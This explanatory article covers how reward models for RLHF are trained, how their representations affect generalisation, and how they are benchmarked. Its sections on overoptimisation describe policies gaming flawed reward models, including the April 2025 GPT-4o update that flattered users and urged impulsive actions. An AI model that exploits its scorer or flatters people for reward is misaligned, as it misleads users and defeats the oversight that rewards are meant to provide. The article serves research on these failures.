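# Representation learning for reward models and how well they generalise

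## What is a reward model, and where does its representation come from?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another AI system in place of a human judge. Developers mostly use them to train chatbots and other systems based on large language models. The language model generates a response, the reward model scores it, and training makes higher-scoring responses more likely. A reward model may score millions of responses that no person has rated, so its usefulness depends on how well it generalises, meaning how closely its scores match human judgement on inputs unlike its training data.

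Reward models are needed because pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and good prediction does not guarantee a helpful answer. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this an "objective mismatch" and points out that for many goals nobody can write down the right objective. Its example is humour. No formula measures how funny a reply is, but most people can say which of two jokes they prefer.

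### Training from human preferences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these comparisons into a training signal. Christiano and colleagues popularised it in 2017 with work on Atari games and simulated robots, and developers later applied it to language models. It has three steps.

Developers begin by collecting preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks one response as chosen and the other as rejected. The label can come from a paid annotator, an expert or another AI system. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA assembled 82,000 pairs for *Nemotron-Cascade*. One source was a public dataset of 40,000 pairs that annotators had graded from −3 to 3, which fell to 36,000 after the researchers dropped ties. They also created pairs by giving a strong language model a slightly off-topic version of a prompt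 and using its fluent but misdirected answer as the rejected response. The chosen response was a weaker model's answer to the real prompt. They used the strong model for the rejected response because a bad answer from a weak model would have been too easy to spot.

Next, developers fit a reward model to the pairs, so that chosen responses score above rejected ones.

In the last step they apply the scores to a policy, the model they want to improve. The simplest way is best-of-n: draw n responses from the policy and keep the one with the highest score. That leaves the policy's weights alone. Reinforcement learning changes them, raising the probability of responses that score well. A common algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), maximises

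total reward = r(x, y) − η · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x. The KL term measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as, and η sets the price of moving. Wang and colleagues used a different algorithm and no KL term. Their policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and each response earned credit according to how far its score lay above or below the group's average.

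### From text to a score

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next token with a small layer that outputs a single number. This small layer is called the reward head, and the rest of the network is called the backbone.

To score a response, the software joins it to its prompt and feeds the combined text through the backbone. At each layer the backbone computes a vector for every token, typically several thousand numbers long. This vector is the token's hidden state, or representation. In a language model that reads left to right, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the last token is the only one whose hidden state can reflect the entire text. The reward head takes the last token's hidden state h from the final layer and multiplies it by a vector of learned weights u:

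r = u·h = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ + … + u_d h_d

According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard method discards a reward model's outputs at all tokens except the one used for the score, in both training and use.

The head is much smaller than the backbone. Wang and colleagues put a linear head, with one weight for each entry of h, on a backbone of 72 billion parameters. The score is a weighted sum of those entries, so it can reflect only what the backbone has encoded in h. If the backbone maps a sound proof and a flawed one to the same h, no choice of u can give them different scores. If h shifts in the direction of u whenever an answer gets longer, length raises the score, whether or not that is intended. How a reward model behaves on unfamiliar text therefore depends largely on its hidden states.

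### The Bradley–Terry loss

Preference labels say which response is better and never by how much, so developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly all of them use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the probability that item i beats item j to i's share of their combined strength. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that writing each strength as e^r turns this into

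P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_c − r_r), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The training loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, −log σ(r_c − r_r), averaged over all the pairs.

If the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the difference is 1.0, the probability is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the annotator had preferred the other response, the same scores would give a probability of 0.27 and a loss of 1.31. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss, and pairs whose scores are in the wrong order have the most influence on the adjustment.

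The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 give the same loss as scores of 2.0 and 1.0, so a single score of 2.0 means nothing without another score to compare it with. For this reason, *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports score differences for each configuration.

The loss also never reaches zero. Widening the gap in the example from 1.0 to 3.0 lowers the loss from 0.31 to 0.05, and a wider gap would lower it further, so longer training keeps widening the gap between scores in pairs that the model already ranks correctly. According to Lambert, most developers train for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. Wang and colleagues tried longer schedules and got their best results from one pass.

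None of this requires human values to be a single number. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training as logistic regression on score differences, and treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation that is useful because it gives a simple loss.

### How much of the backbone to change

Developers can let the loss alter all of the backbone, a little of it, or none.

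When the backbone is frozen, training changes only the head. This takes little compute and leaves the pretrained hidden states unchanged, but they came from learning to predict text and may not separate good answers from bad ones clearly enough. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, using a backbone of about 2 billion parameters and 400,000 preference pairs. Guessing would rank 50% of held-out pairs correctly. The frozen version ranked 63.8% correctly, even with a more flexible head than the linear one above, and a version with a trainable backbone ranked 72.1% correctly.

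Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead keeps the original weight matrices fixed and trains a small correction to each, which is the product of two thin matrices. A rank-16 correction to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in the matrix itself. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* combines a LoRA adapter in the backbone with a fully trained scoring layer.

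Changing the backbone also carries a risk, because the reward head starts with random weights. For each pair, the Bradley–Terry loss pushes the chosen response's hidden state along u and the rejected response's hidden state the opposite way, so the first updates move the hidden states along a random direction. Yang and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that this can distort pretrained features and harm performance on unfamiliar data.

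### What representation learning means here

In a loose sense every reward model with a trainable backbone learns a representation, since fitting the labels changes the hidden states. The term has a narrower meaning in what follows: adding an objective or a constraint that shapes the hidden states, beyond fitting the preference labels. Yang and colleagues provide a typical case. They keep the original next-token layer alongside the reward head, so that both read the same hidden states, and minimise

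total loss = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text-generation loss

with α setting the balance. The second term keeps the hidden states usable for writing text while the first adapts them to scoring it.

The argument for an extra term is that preference labels only weakly constrain the model. Tens of thousands of comparisons cannot determine billions of weights, so many different settings of those weights will rank the training pairs equally well. If the chosen responses also tend to be longer, a model that measures length can fit the data about as well as one that measures quality, and the labels alone do little to favour quality over length. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning one that correlates with the labels but is not what people value. Chaudhari and colleagues attribute misgeneralisation to this combination of scarce feedback and a flexible function, using the term to mean wrong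 rewards on inputs outside the training data.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

Researchers call test data in-distribution when it resembles the training data and out-of-distribution when it does not. The term "out-of-distribution" covers several situations. A reward model's training pairs might, for example, consist of everyday questions about cooking and travel.

The mildest change is a new prompt, such as a recipe question that appears in none of the pairs. Wang and colleagues found that RLHF on prompts outside the reward model's distribution often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, and they used only prompts from the reward model's own preference data.

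A second change alters the wording but not the content. "Take it with food" and "have something to eat when you take it" are the same advice and should get the same score. The loss does not enforce this, because it covers only the pairs in the training data.

A reward model may also have to score responses from a new domain, as when the cooking-and-travel model is given a mathematical proof. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues left maths prompts in the RLHF stage and saw a 2% drop on AIME25, a set of competition problems. The effect is small and the test is short, but they took the problem seriously enough to remove maths and competitive programming from that stage.

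The last kind of shift, unlike the others, is caused by optimising the policy against the reward model. As the policy changes, its responses become less like those in the preference data and move towards whatever scores well, including responses that score well by mistake. In the same project, larger reward models handled such responses better. Responses cut off by the length limit got low scores, apparently because the reward model's training data contained no unfinished responses, and this usefully discouraged rambling. That was lucky, since the reward model could as easily have given unfamiliar responses high scores.

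Published tests seldom separate the effect of unfamiliar prompts from that of unfamiliar responses. Yang and colleagues, for example, count three test sets as out-of-distribution because both the prompts and the responses differ from their training data. A gain on such a set shows that a method helps with unfamiliar material, but not whether it helps with new prompts, new responses or both.

### Overoptimisation

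When drift and scoring errors reinforce each other, the policy's reward model score keeps rising while its real quality stalls or falls. This is overoptimisation, also commonly called reward hacking.

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025 is a public example of how a flawed reward can go wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The training had included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In OpenAI's account, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". The likely mechanism is that people tend to click thumbs-up when a reply agrees with them, so agreement raises the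 score, and a policy that optimises the score hard enough ends up agreeing with everything. The clicks carried information about quality, but they stopped being a good guide to it once a policy was optimising for them.

The KL term in the PPO formula is one defence against bad scores, because it keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text that the reward model scores more reliably. It limits the damage from a bad score but doesn't correct the score. Representation learning is supposed to make the scores themselves more accurate.

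### Where learned reward models are still in use

For a growing share of training, developers don't need a learned reward model. A program can compare the answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible, because such a program costs almost nothing to run, returns the same score every time and has no learned weaknesses to exploit. The program can still score answers wrongly if its rule is flawed, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that rules work only for tasks with an unambiguous right answer.

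Learned scores remain standard for open-ended work, which falls outside that limit. Wang and colleagues first trained for general helpfulness with their 72-billion-parameter reward model, then switched to automatic checkers for maths and code. In *GLM-5* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai describes a mixture of rules and learned rewards for tasks such as writing, translation and role-play.

Many developers now use a generative reward model, a language model that writes out an assessment before it gives a score or a ranking. NVIDIA replaced the scalar model of its first Nemotron-Cascade with a generative one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), and used one again for chat training in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026). StepFun pairs checkers with a generative model in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest, dropping scalar reward models entirely and using the policy itself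 as the generative reward model, guided by rubrics (written lists of criteria).

The usual reason for choosing generative reward models over Bradley–Terry ones is that they are thought to generalise better and so reduce reward hacking, a claim for which *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several earlier papers. Z.ai found scalar models easier to exploit but also steadier and more efficient to train with, and it kept both kinds. In the comparisons in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scalar models did better than generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters but gained little from growing to 70 billion, while generative models improved substantially between 7 and 32 billion. The reward head on a hidden state is thus becoming less common in the largest training runs, but it remains a strong choice for small models and wherever generating a written assessment for every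 response would take too much compute.

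## How is the quality of a reward model measured?

The most direct way to judge a reward model is to train a policy with it and see whether people prefer the result. This requires a separate training run for every candidate, which Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, consider prohibitively expensive. Researchers mostly use cheaper tests, in which the reward model scores responses whose relative quality is known, and they check whether the scores agree with that ranking. Researchers disagree about whether good results on these tests lead to good policies.

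### Pairwise accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one.

The highest achievable accuracy is often well below 100%, because people disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He et al., 2026) cites agreement of about 63% between annotators on a widely used preference dataset from Anthropic. If 75% of people favoured one response in every pair, two random annotators would agree about 63% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). A model that always picked the majority's favourite would match 75% of individual votes, the most any model could achieve, so 72% on such data would be close to the limit. The limit also varies with the question. In another dataset with repeated votes, annotators favoured opposite responses for overall quality in 46% of pairs, but agreed completely on 87% of the harmlessness examples.

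### The margin between scores

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the gap between two scores. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gives 4.48 to a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". Pairwise accuracy counts this as a full success, although under the Bradley–Terry formula a gap of 0.01 gives a probability of barely over 50% that the correct sentence is preferred. A longer version of the wrong answer scores 4.66, higher than the correct one.

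The margin, r_c − r_r, is the difference between the two scores. It has no fixed unit, since doubling every score doubles every margin without changing any ranking. The average margins of two reward models are therefore comparable only when their scores are on a common scale.

Large margins between equally good answers are also undesirable. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with questions that have several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 2.0 and "brown" 1.5. Both right answers beat the wrong one, so its accuracy is perfect. But "red" leads "green" by 3.0, while "green" leads "brown" by only 0.5. A policy trained on these scores would gain far more reward from changing "green" to "red" than from changing "brown" to "green". The benchmark therefore gives extra credit when the gap between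 right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities implied by its scores match how often people agree with it. For example, a score gap of 1.0 between two responses implies a probability of 0.73 that people prefer the higher-scoring one. If the model is calibrated, annotators will prefer that response in about 73 of 100 pairs with this gap. Doubling all the scores would raise the implied probability to 0.88 without changing the annotators' votes or the model's accuracy, so the model would become overconfident.

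The Brier score measures this as the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct ranking and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. In the example, the doubling raises the score from 0.20 to 0.22, and a model that always predicted 0.5 would get 0.25. Frick and colleagues include a Brier score in their benchmark, but they apply it to how a reward model ranks 20 chatbots, not to single pairs.

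How much calibration matters depends on how the reward model is used. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so rescaling them has no effect. In PPO with a KL term, doubling the scores while keeping η fixed halves the relative weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

A related test checks whether a reward model is less certain where it is more often wrong. When Wang, He and colleagues excluded the 30% of helpfulness pairs on which their model was least certain, its accuracy rose from 80.8% to 88.1%. This shows that the model's uncertainty estimates help predict its errors, but a model can pass this test and still be overconfident throughout.

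### AUROC

Some test sets have many responses to each prompt, each labelled right or wrong. Researchers can then use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of right responses that score above a threshold against the share of wrong responses that do, as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly drawn right response outscores a randomly drawn wrong one, so random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

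Pooling responses to different prompts can make a good reward model look bad. Suppose the right and wrong answers to one prompt score 5.0 and 4.0, and those to a second prompt score 2.0 and 1.0. Pairwise accuracy is 100%. In the pool, the wrong answer at 4.0 outscores the right answer at 2.0, so the model ranks only three of the four right–wrong combinations correctly and AUROC is 0.75. Bradley–Terry training only compares responses to the same prompt, so it doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. Frick and colleagues rescale each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1 before pooling them, which would raise the AUROC in this example to 1.0.

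### RewardBench and RM-Bench

RewardBench (2024) was the first widely used benchmark for language reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with one chosen and one rejected response. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) lists these as 358 chat prompts, 456 harder chat prompts, 740 reasoning prompts and 1,431 safety prompts. Many of the pairs come from existing chatbot tests. Others were added, including adversarial examples, pairs of correct and buggy programs, and requests that a model should or should not refuse.

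*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that RewardBench scores were close to saturation by March 2026 and that the benchmark favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. Training data has also overlapped with the benchmark. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that the second release of the Skywork preference dataset, a popular source of about 80,000 training pairs, left out 4,957 pairs that overlapped with RewardBench prompts. Researchers still use RewardBench, for instance in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), but a high score no longer distinguishes good reward models from each other.

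Earlier benchmarks often took the chosen response from a strong language model and the rejected one from a weak model, so a reward model could score well by recognising the strong model's style. Liu and colleagues built RM-Bench to avoid this, usually by taking both responses from GPT-4o. For chat, they made GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and annotators checked both versions. For maths and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one right and one wrong solution to each problem. Safety is a partial exception, because the harmful responses come from a different, uncensored model. That may be one reason the best reward model in 2024 scored 95.7% on safety but only 60.6% on maths and 54.5% on code.

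Each response in RM-Bench has three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Easy" accuracy covers the three comparisons in which the right answer has the more elaborate style, "normal" accuracy the three in which the styles match, and "hard" accuracy the three in which the wrong answer is more elaborate. The best overall model in 2024 scored 89.0% on easy comparisons, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones, where random guessing would score 50%.

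Accuracy on hard comparisons can be misleading, because a bias towards short answers raises it. In the same results, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct scored 69.4% on hard comparisons and 57.5% on easy ones. A model that ignored style would score about the same on both, so the gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone.

Newer models have narrowed that gap. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces scores for the second generation of Skywork reward models, trained on up to 40 million pairs. Between the versions with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters, accuracy rises from 54.8% to 70.1% on hard comparisons, but only from 90.3% to 91.9% on easy ones.

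### PPE and RewardBench 2

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. The first consists of 16,038 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots. The second tests correctness with 2,555 prompts from five existing benchmarks of knowledge, maths, science, programming and instruction following. Each prompt has 32 responses from a single language model, and a program marks each response right or wrong. The researchers dropped most prompts on which under 10% or over 90% of the responses were right. Language models made the errors in this part on their own, so these errors are more like those a reward model meets in use than planted errors are.

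PPE also includes best-of-k curves. For each k from 1 to 32, researchers draw k responses, select the one the reward model scores highest, and record how often it is correct. A reliable reward model's curve keeps rising. If the curve turns down, the extra samples have included wrong answers that the reward model scores too highly. Many reward models' curves turned down on the programming prompts. The benchmark provides a first check for overoptimisation that takes little compute, although choosing among 32 samples is only mild optimisation.

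In 2024 the best reward model averaged 69% on pairs from the correctness part. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, none of the reward models or language-model judges scored above 63%.

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions from real chatbot users, and Malik and colleagues checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common language-model tests. In five of the six domains, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones. The reward model must score the right one highest, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. The sixth domain contains the rainbow-type questions described above.

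Models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. Some of that drop comes from having to beat three wrong responses at once instead of one. A reward model that wins each comparison 90% of the time would beat all three only 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time if its errors were independent. Errors on the same prompt tend to occur together, so the real effect is smaller, but a fall from 90% to 73% would not by itself show that the new prompts were harder.

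| Benchmark | Test | Chance | High score reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | one pair per prompt | 50% | close to saturation |
| RM-Bench | nine pairs per prompt, in mixed styles | 50% | 92.8% |
| PPE, user votes | agreement with individual votes | 50% | 70.6% |
| PPE, correctness | right answer against wrong answer | 50% | 75.1% |
| RewardBench 2 | one right answer among four, in most domains | 25% | 85.0% |

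The figures for RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 come from *Skill-RM* (2026), and the PPE figures come from Wang, He and colleagues, whose comparison leaves out the strongest Skywork model. The best RewardBench 2 score was already 84.1% in 2025. The benchmark has so few prompts that sampling error alone is about one point, so 85.0% is not clearly an improvement. These scores are also averages, and accuracy varies widely between domains. The 2025 leader scored 98.4% on spotting off-topic answers but 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding the letter u. Most of the remaining room for improvement is in instruction following and maths.

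Several benchmarks cover what the general ones leave out. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) covers law, and *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) covers long research reports. *UXBench Pro* (2026) tests whether a reward model captures the preferences of different users, which benchmarks with a single correct label per pair cannot measure. *RubricBench* (2026) is the closest to a general successor. It selects difficult pairs from existing preference data and adds human-written criteria, and it criticises older benchmarks for outdated or trivial instructions. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) replaces fixed test sets with a search for the pairs on which reward models disagree most.

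### The gold reward model test

All these benchmarks use responses collected in advance, so they can't show what happens when a policy searches for responses that a particular reward model overrates. In a simulated robot task, researchers often know the true reward function and can measure a learned one's distance from it with a metric such as EPIC. Nobody can write down the true reward for a helpful answer, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges.

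Their gold reward model had 6 billion parameters. A policy generated pairs of responses, and the researchers labelled the one the gold model scored higher as chosen. This gave them 100,000 comparisons, and they kept 10% for validation. They then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, which they called proxies, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

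Gao and colleagues plot the proxy and gold scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy, shifting each reward model's scores so that the starting policy averages zero. The proxy score climbs steadily, while the gold score climbs at first, levels off and then falls. The gold score's peak shows how far a policy can be optimised against the proxy before further optimisation lowers the gold score.

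For best-of-n, nobody needs to estimate the KL divergence, because it follows from n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This follows from ranking every response the policy could write by its proxy score, with u as a response's position from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses, which is ln n + (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. This is 0 for n = 1, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.0 for n = 405. Reaching 10 takes about 60,000 samples, so moving the policy very far with best-of-n takes a lot of compute.

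With d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gold score under best-of-n closely follows

gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the gold score would peak at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 or about 150 samples, and would be back at its starting level at a KL divergence of 16. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000. PPO follows a similar curve with log d in place of d inside the brackets, but it uses far more KL divergence for the same improvement. Comparing the two methods at equal KL would therefore be misleading.

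Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the test with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 would therefore raise the limit by only about 11%.

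The main objection to the test is that the gold model is itself a flawed reward model. If it overrates long answers, a proxy that also overrates them will score better for it. The risk is greatest when both models come from similar sources. For example, Yang and colleagues trained their gold model on the whole of one preference dataset and drew their proxies' 20,000 pairs from the same dataset. Aouad and colleagues reduced this problem by building their proxies on a different family of language models from their gold model, but the proxies still learn only the gold model's preferences. The test therefore measures how well a proxy withstands optimisation when the target is known, but only people can judge whether that target was right.

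### Measures of transfer between datasets

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, measure how well reward models carry over from one preference dataset to another. They work in a setting called weak-to-strong generalisation. A small reward model, the teacher, learns from true labels and then labels new pairs, and a larger model, the student, learns from the teacher's labels. The setting imitates a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Three measures compare the student's pairwise accuracy with the teacher's:

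- Weak-to-Strong Raw Gain (WRG), which comes from earlier work, is the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on the source dataset, the one they trained on.
- Absolute OOD Gain (AOG) is the same difference on a target dataset that neither of them trained on.
- Net Transfer Score (NTS) is AOG minus any accuracy the student lost relative to the teacher on the source dataset. If the student lost nothing there, NTS equals AOG.

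One experiment used HelpSteer3, a dataset of graded human preferences, as the source and Anthropic's helpfulness data as the target. The teacher had 1 billion parameters and the student 8 billion. The student was trained with SEAM, an existing method in which the strong model writes out reasons before the weak model chooses a label.

| | HelpSteer3 (source) | Anthropic Helpful (target) |
|---|---|---|
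| Teacher's accuracy | 74.03 | 52.96 |
| Student's accuracy | 58.36 | 62.91 |
| Difference | WRG = −15.67 | AOG = +9.95 |

NTS is 9.95 − 15.67 = −5.72. The student looks like a success on the target alone, but its NTS is negative because it lost more on the source than it gained on the target. The penalty weights a point lost on the source and a point gained on the target equally, a choice that may not suit a developer who cares only about the target.

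All three measures are relative to the teacher, so a poor teacher makes them look better, and this teacher was barely above chance on the target. The student's 62.91% is still well below the 72.64% that an 8-billion-parameter model reached after training directly on the target's true labels.

### What "out-of-distribution" usually means

Weak labels do not explain that shortfall, because the same 8-billion-parameter model scored only 60.98% on the Anthropic data when trained on HelpSteer3's true labels. The two datasets differ in many ways. Prompts average 565 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 162 in the Anthropic set, and chosen responses average 389 and 56. HelpSteer3's labels come from several annotators' graded judgements, while the Anthropic labels come from a simple choice between two responses. If the two groups of annotators had different preferences, even a reward model that learned the first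 group's preferences perfectly would disagree with some of the second group's labels. Le and colleagues say that their tests cannot separate these causes.

The same caution applies to many papers that report out-of-distribution accuracy, because the term often just means accuracy on another public preference dataset. The three out-of-distribution sets that Yang and colleagues used, for example, are RewardBench, MT-Bench and another public dataset. Researchers understandably use these datasets because they are free and already labelled, while testing on responses from a policy that has drifted during training means paying for new labels. But public datasets can overlap. Some RewardBench pairs come from MT-Bench, so gains on both are not fully independent evidence. These sets also don't contain responses that a policy has optimised against the reward model under test.

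A test is easier to interpret when it changes one thing at a time. reWordBench, for example, rewords its inputs without changing their meaning, so differences in annotators' tastes cannot explain a drop in accuracy.

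## What does a reward model inherit from its pretrained base model?

A reward model starts with what its backbone learned in pretraining. Some of this is useful, because a network trained on a wide range of essays, recipes and programs may already separate good ones from bad ones in its hidden states. The reward model may also inherit unwanted traits, such as a leaning towards certain values that came from the pretraining text rather than from annotators.

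### Reading preferences from frozen features

Freezing the backbone is the most direct way to measure the useful part of what a reward model inherits. Yang and colleagues compared frozen and trainable backbones at three training set sizes, using Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 2B. Each table cell gives pairwise accuracy in per cent, first for the frozen backbone and then for the trainable one.

| Training pairs | Unified-Feedback (in-distribution) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
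|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 62.2 / 66.1 | 68.8 / 65.1 | 67.6 / 67.7 |
| 40,000 | 63.9 / 68.8 | 68.6 / 70.3 | 68.2 / 69.1 |
| 400,000 | 63.8 / 72.1 | 66.4 / 73.4 | 69.5 / 71.2 |

The training pairs came from Unified-Feedback. HHH-Alignment tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench consists of human judgements of chatbot answers.

Fifty times more data raised in-distribution accuracy by only 1.6 points for the model with a frozen backbone, compared with 6.0 points for the trainable one. The frozen model's features, rather than a shortage of labels, therefore limited its accuracy. With 400,000 pairs, the trainable model was more accurate on all three test sets, including by 7.0 points on HHH-Alignment.

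With 8,000 pairs, training the backbone improved results on familiar data but lowered the HHH-Alignment score by 3.7 points. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to the distortion that a randomly initialised head can cause. Scores on MT-Bench did not drop, so the evidence for distortion is much weaker than the evidence that frozen features are inadequate when labels are plentiful.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025) viewed frozen features more favourably in *Reusing Embeddings*. They ran Gemma 2B once over every response, saved the resulting embeddings (vectors of 2,048 numbers), and trained small reward models on them. One was a three-layer network with fewer than 600,000 parameters. It took 28 seconds to train on 10,000 examples without a GPU, while fine-tuning Gemma 2B with LoRA took 79 minutes on a GPU. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and a gold reward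 model supplied the labels. The researchers varied the number of pairs from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong labels from about 5% to about 45%.

The small models matched the fine-tuned ones on harmlessness but trailed a fine-tuned Gemma 2B on helpfulness, which gained more from extra and cleaner labels. When labels were few or often wrong, the small models did at least as well as the fine-tuned ones.

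These experiments stop at 10,000 pairs, close to the smallest training set in the table above, so they mostly cover the range where a frozen backbone is competitive. Training set size can't be the whole explanation, because the frozen model in the table trailed by 3.9 points in-distribution even with 8,000 pairs. The type of judgement probably matters too. Whether a reply assists with something dangerous may be a coarse property that pretrained features mark clearly, while choosing the better of two helpful replies may depend on details that those features don't mark clearly. Neither group tested this.

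The most successful frozen backbone had already been trained as a reward model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built ArmoRM on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. They froze the backbone and ran linear regression on saved hidden states, using a CPU, to fit a layer that predicts 19 ratings, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second small network uses the hidden state at the end of the prompt to set the weight of each rating, so safety can count for a lot when a prompt invites a harmful answer and for little when it asks for help with maths. Most of the ratings rose with verbosity, so the researchers subtracted enough of the verbosity rating from each one to bring the correlation to zero.

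ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, just behind a 340-billion-parameter reward model at 89.3. But its backbone came from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model, so preference training had already changed the hidden states. That earlier model scored 83.6 with its original head. ArmoRM's new layers left the backbone unchanged but raised accuracy on the harder chat questions from 65.1% to 76.8% and on reasoning from 86.4% to 97.3%. The hidden states evidently held information that the single original head did not use. Some of the gain may come from extra supervision, since the new layers were trained on eight datasets of ratings and ten of preferences.

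These results suggest that a general-purpose backbone supports a rough judgement of quality. That is enough to compete when preference labels are scarce or unreliable, but with more labels the fixed features limit performance. Preference training makes the features much better, and a head that takes little compute to train can then do well. It would therefore make sense to train the backbone on a large amount of inexpensive preference data before training it on the expensive labels.

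### Pretraining on cheap comparisons

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning. They trained models on millions of comparisons from Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments and Wikipedia edits that reverted suspected vandalism, then fine-tuned them on small datasets covering summarisation, common-sense reasoning and ethics. With 500 fine-tuning pairs, the extra stage significantly improved accuracy in models above about 1 billion parameters but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still benefited, though less.

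Training the model to prefer the correct label, "good" or "bad", for each text transferred better than training it to rank the better text above the worse one. With labels, the model had to score the better text marked "good" above the same text marked "bad", and the worse text marked "bad" above the same text marked "good". Average accuracy after fine-tuning was about 5 points higher than with ranked pairs when there were 500 fine-tuning pairs, and about 2 points higher with 5,000. The researchers' explanation is that ranking teaches the model a particular ordering, such as the tastes of Reddit users, which fine-tuning then has to undo. An experiment with synthetic data appeared to support this.

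The dataset in that work was large for its time, but the researchers did not study how the benefits of the stage grow with more data. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba studied this in *WorldPM*. They first trained a separate 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums, treating the answer with more net votes as the chosen one. The Stack Exchange model scored 84.4 on RewardBench, the Reddit model 77.0 and the Quora model 69.0. A model trained only on Stack Exchange's mathematics board scored 83.3, although most of RewardBench has nothing to do with mathematics, so what it learned from votes on mathematical answers carried over to general chat.

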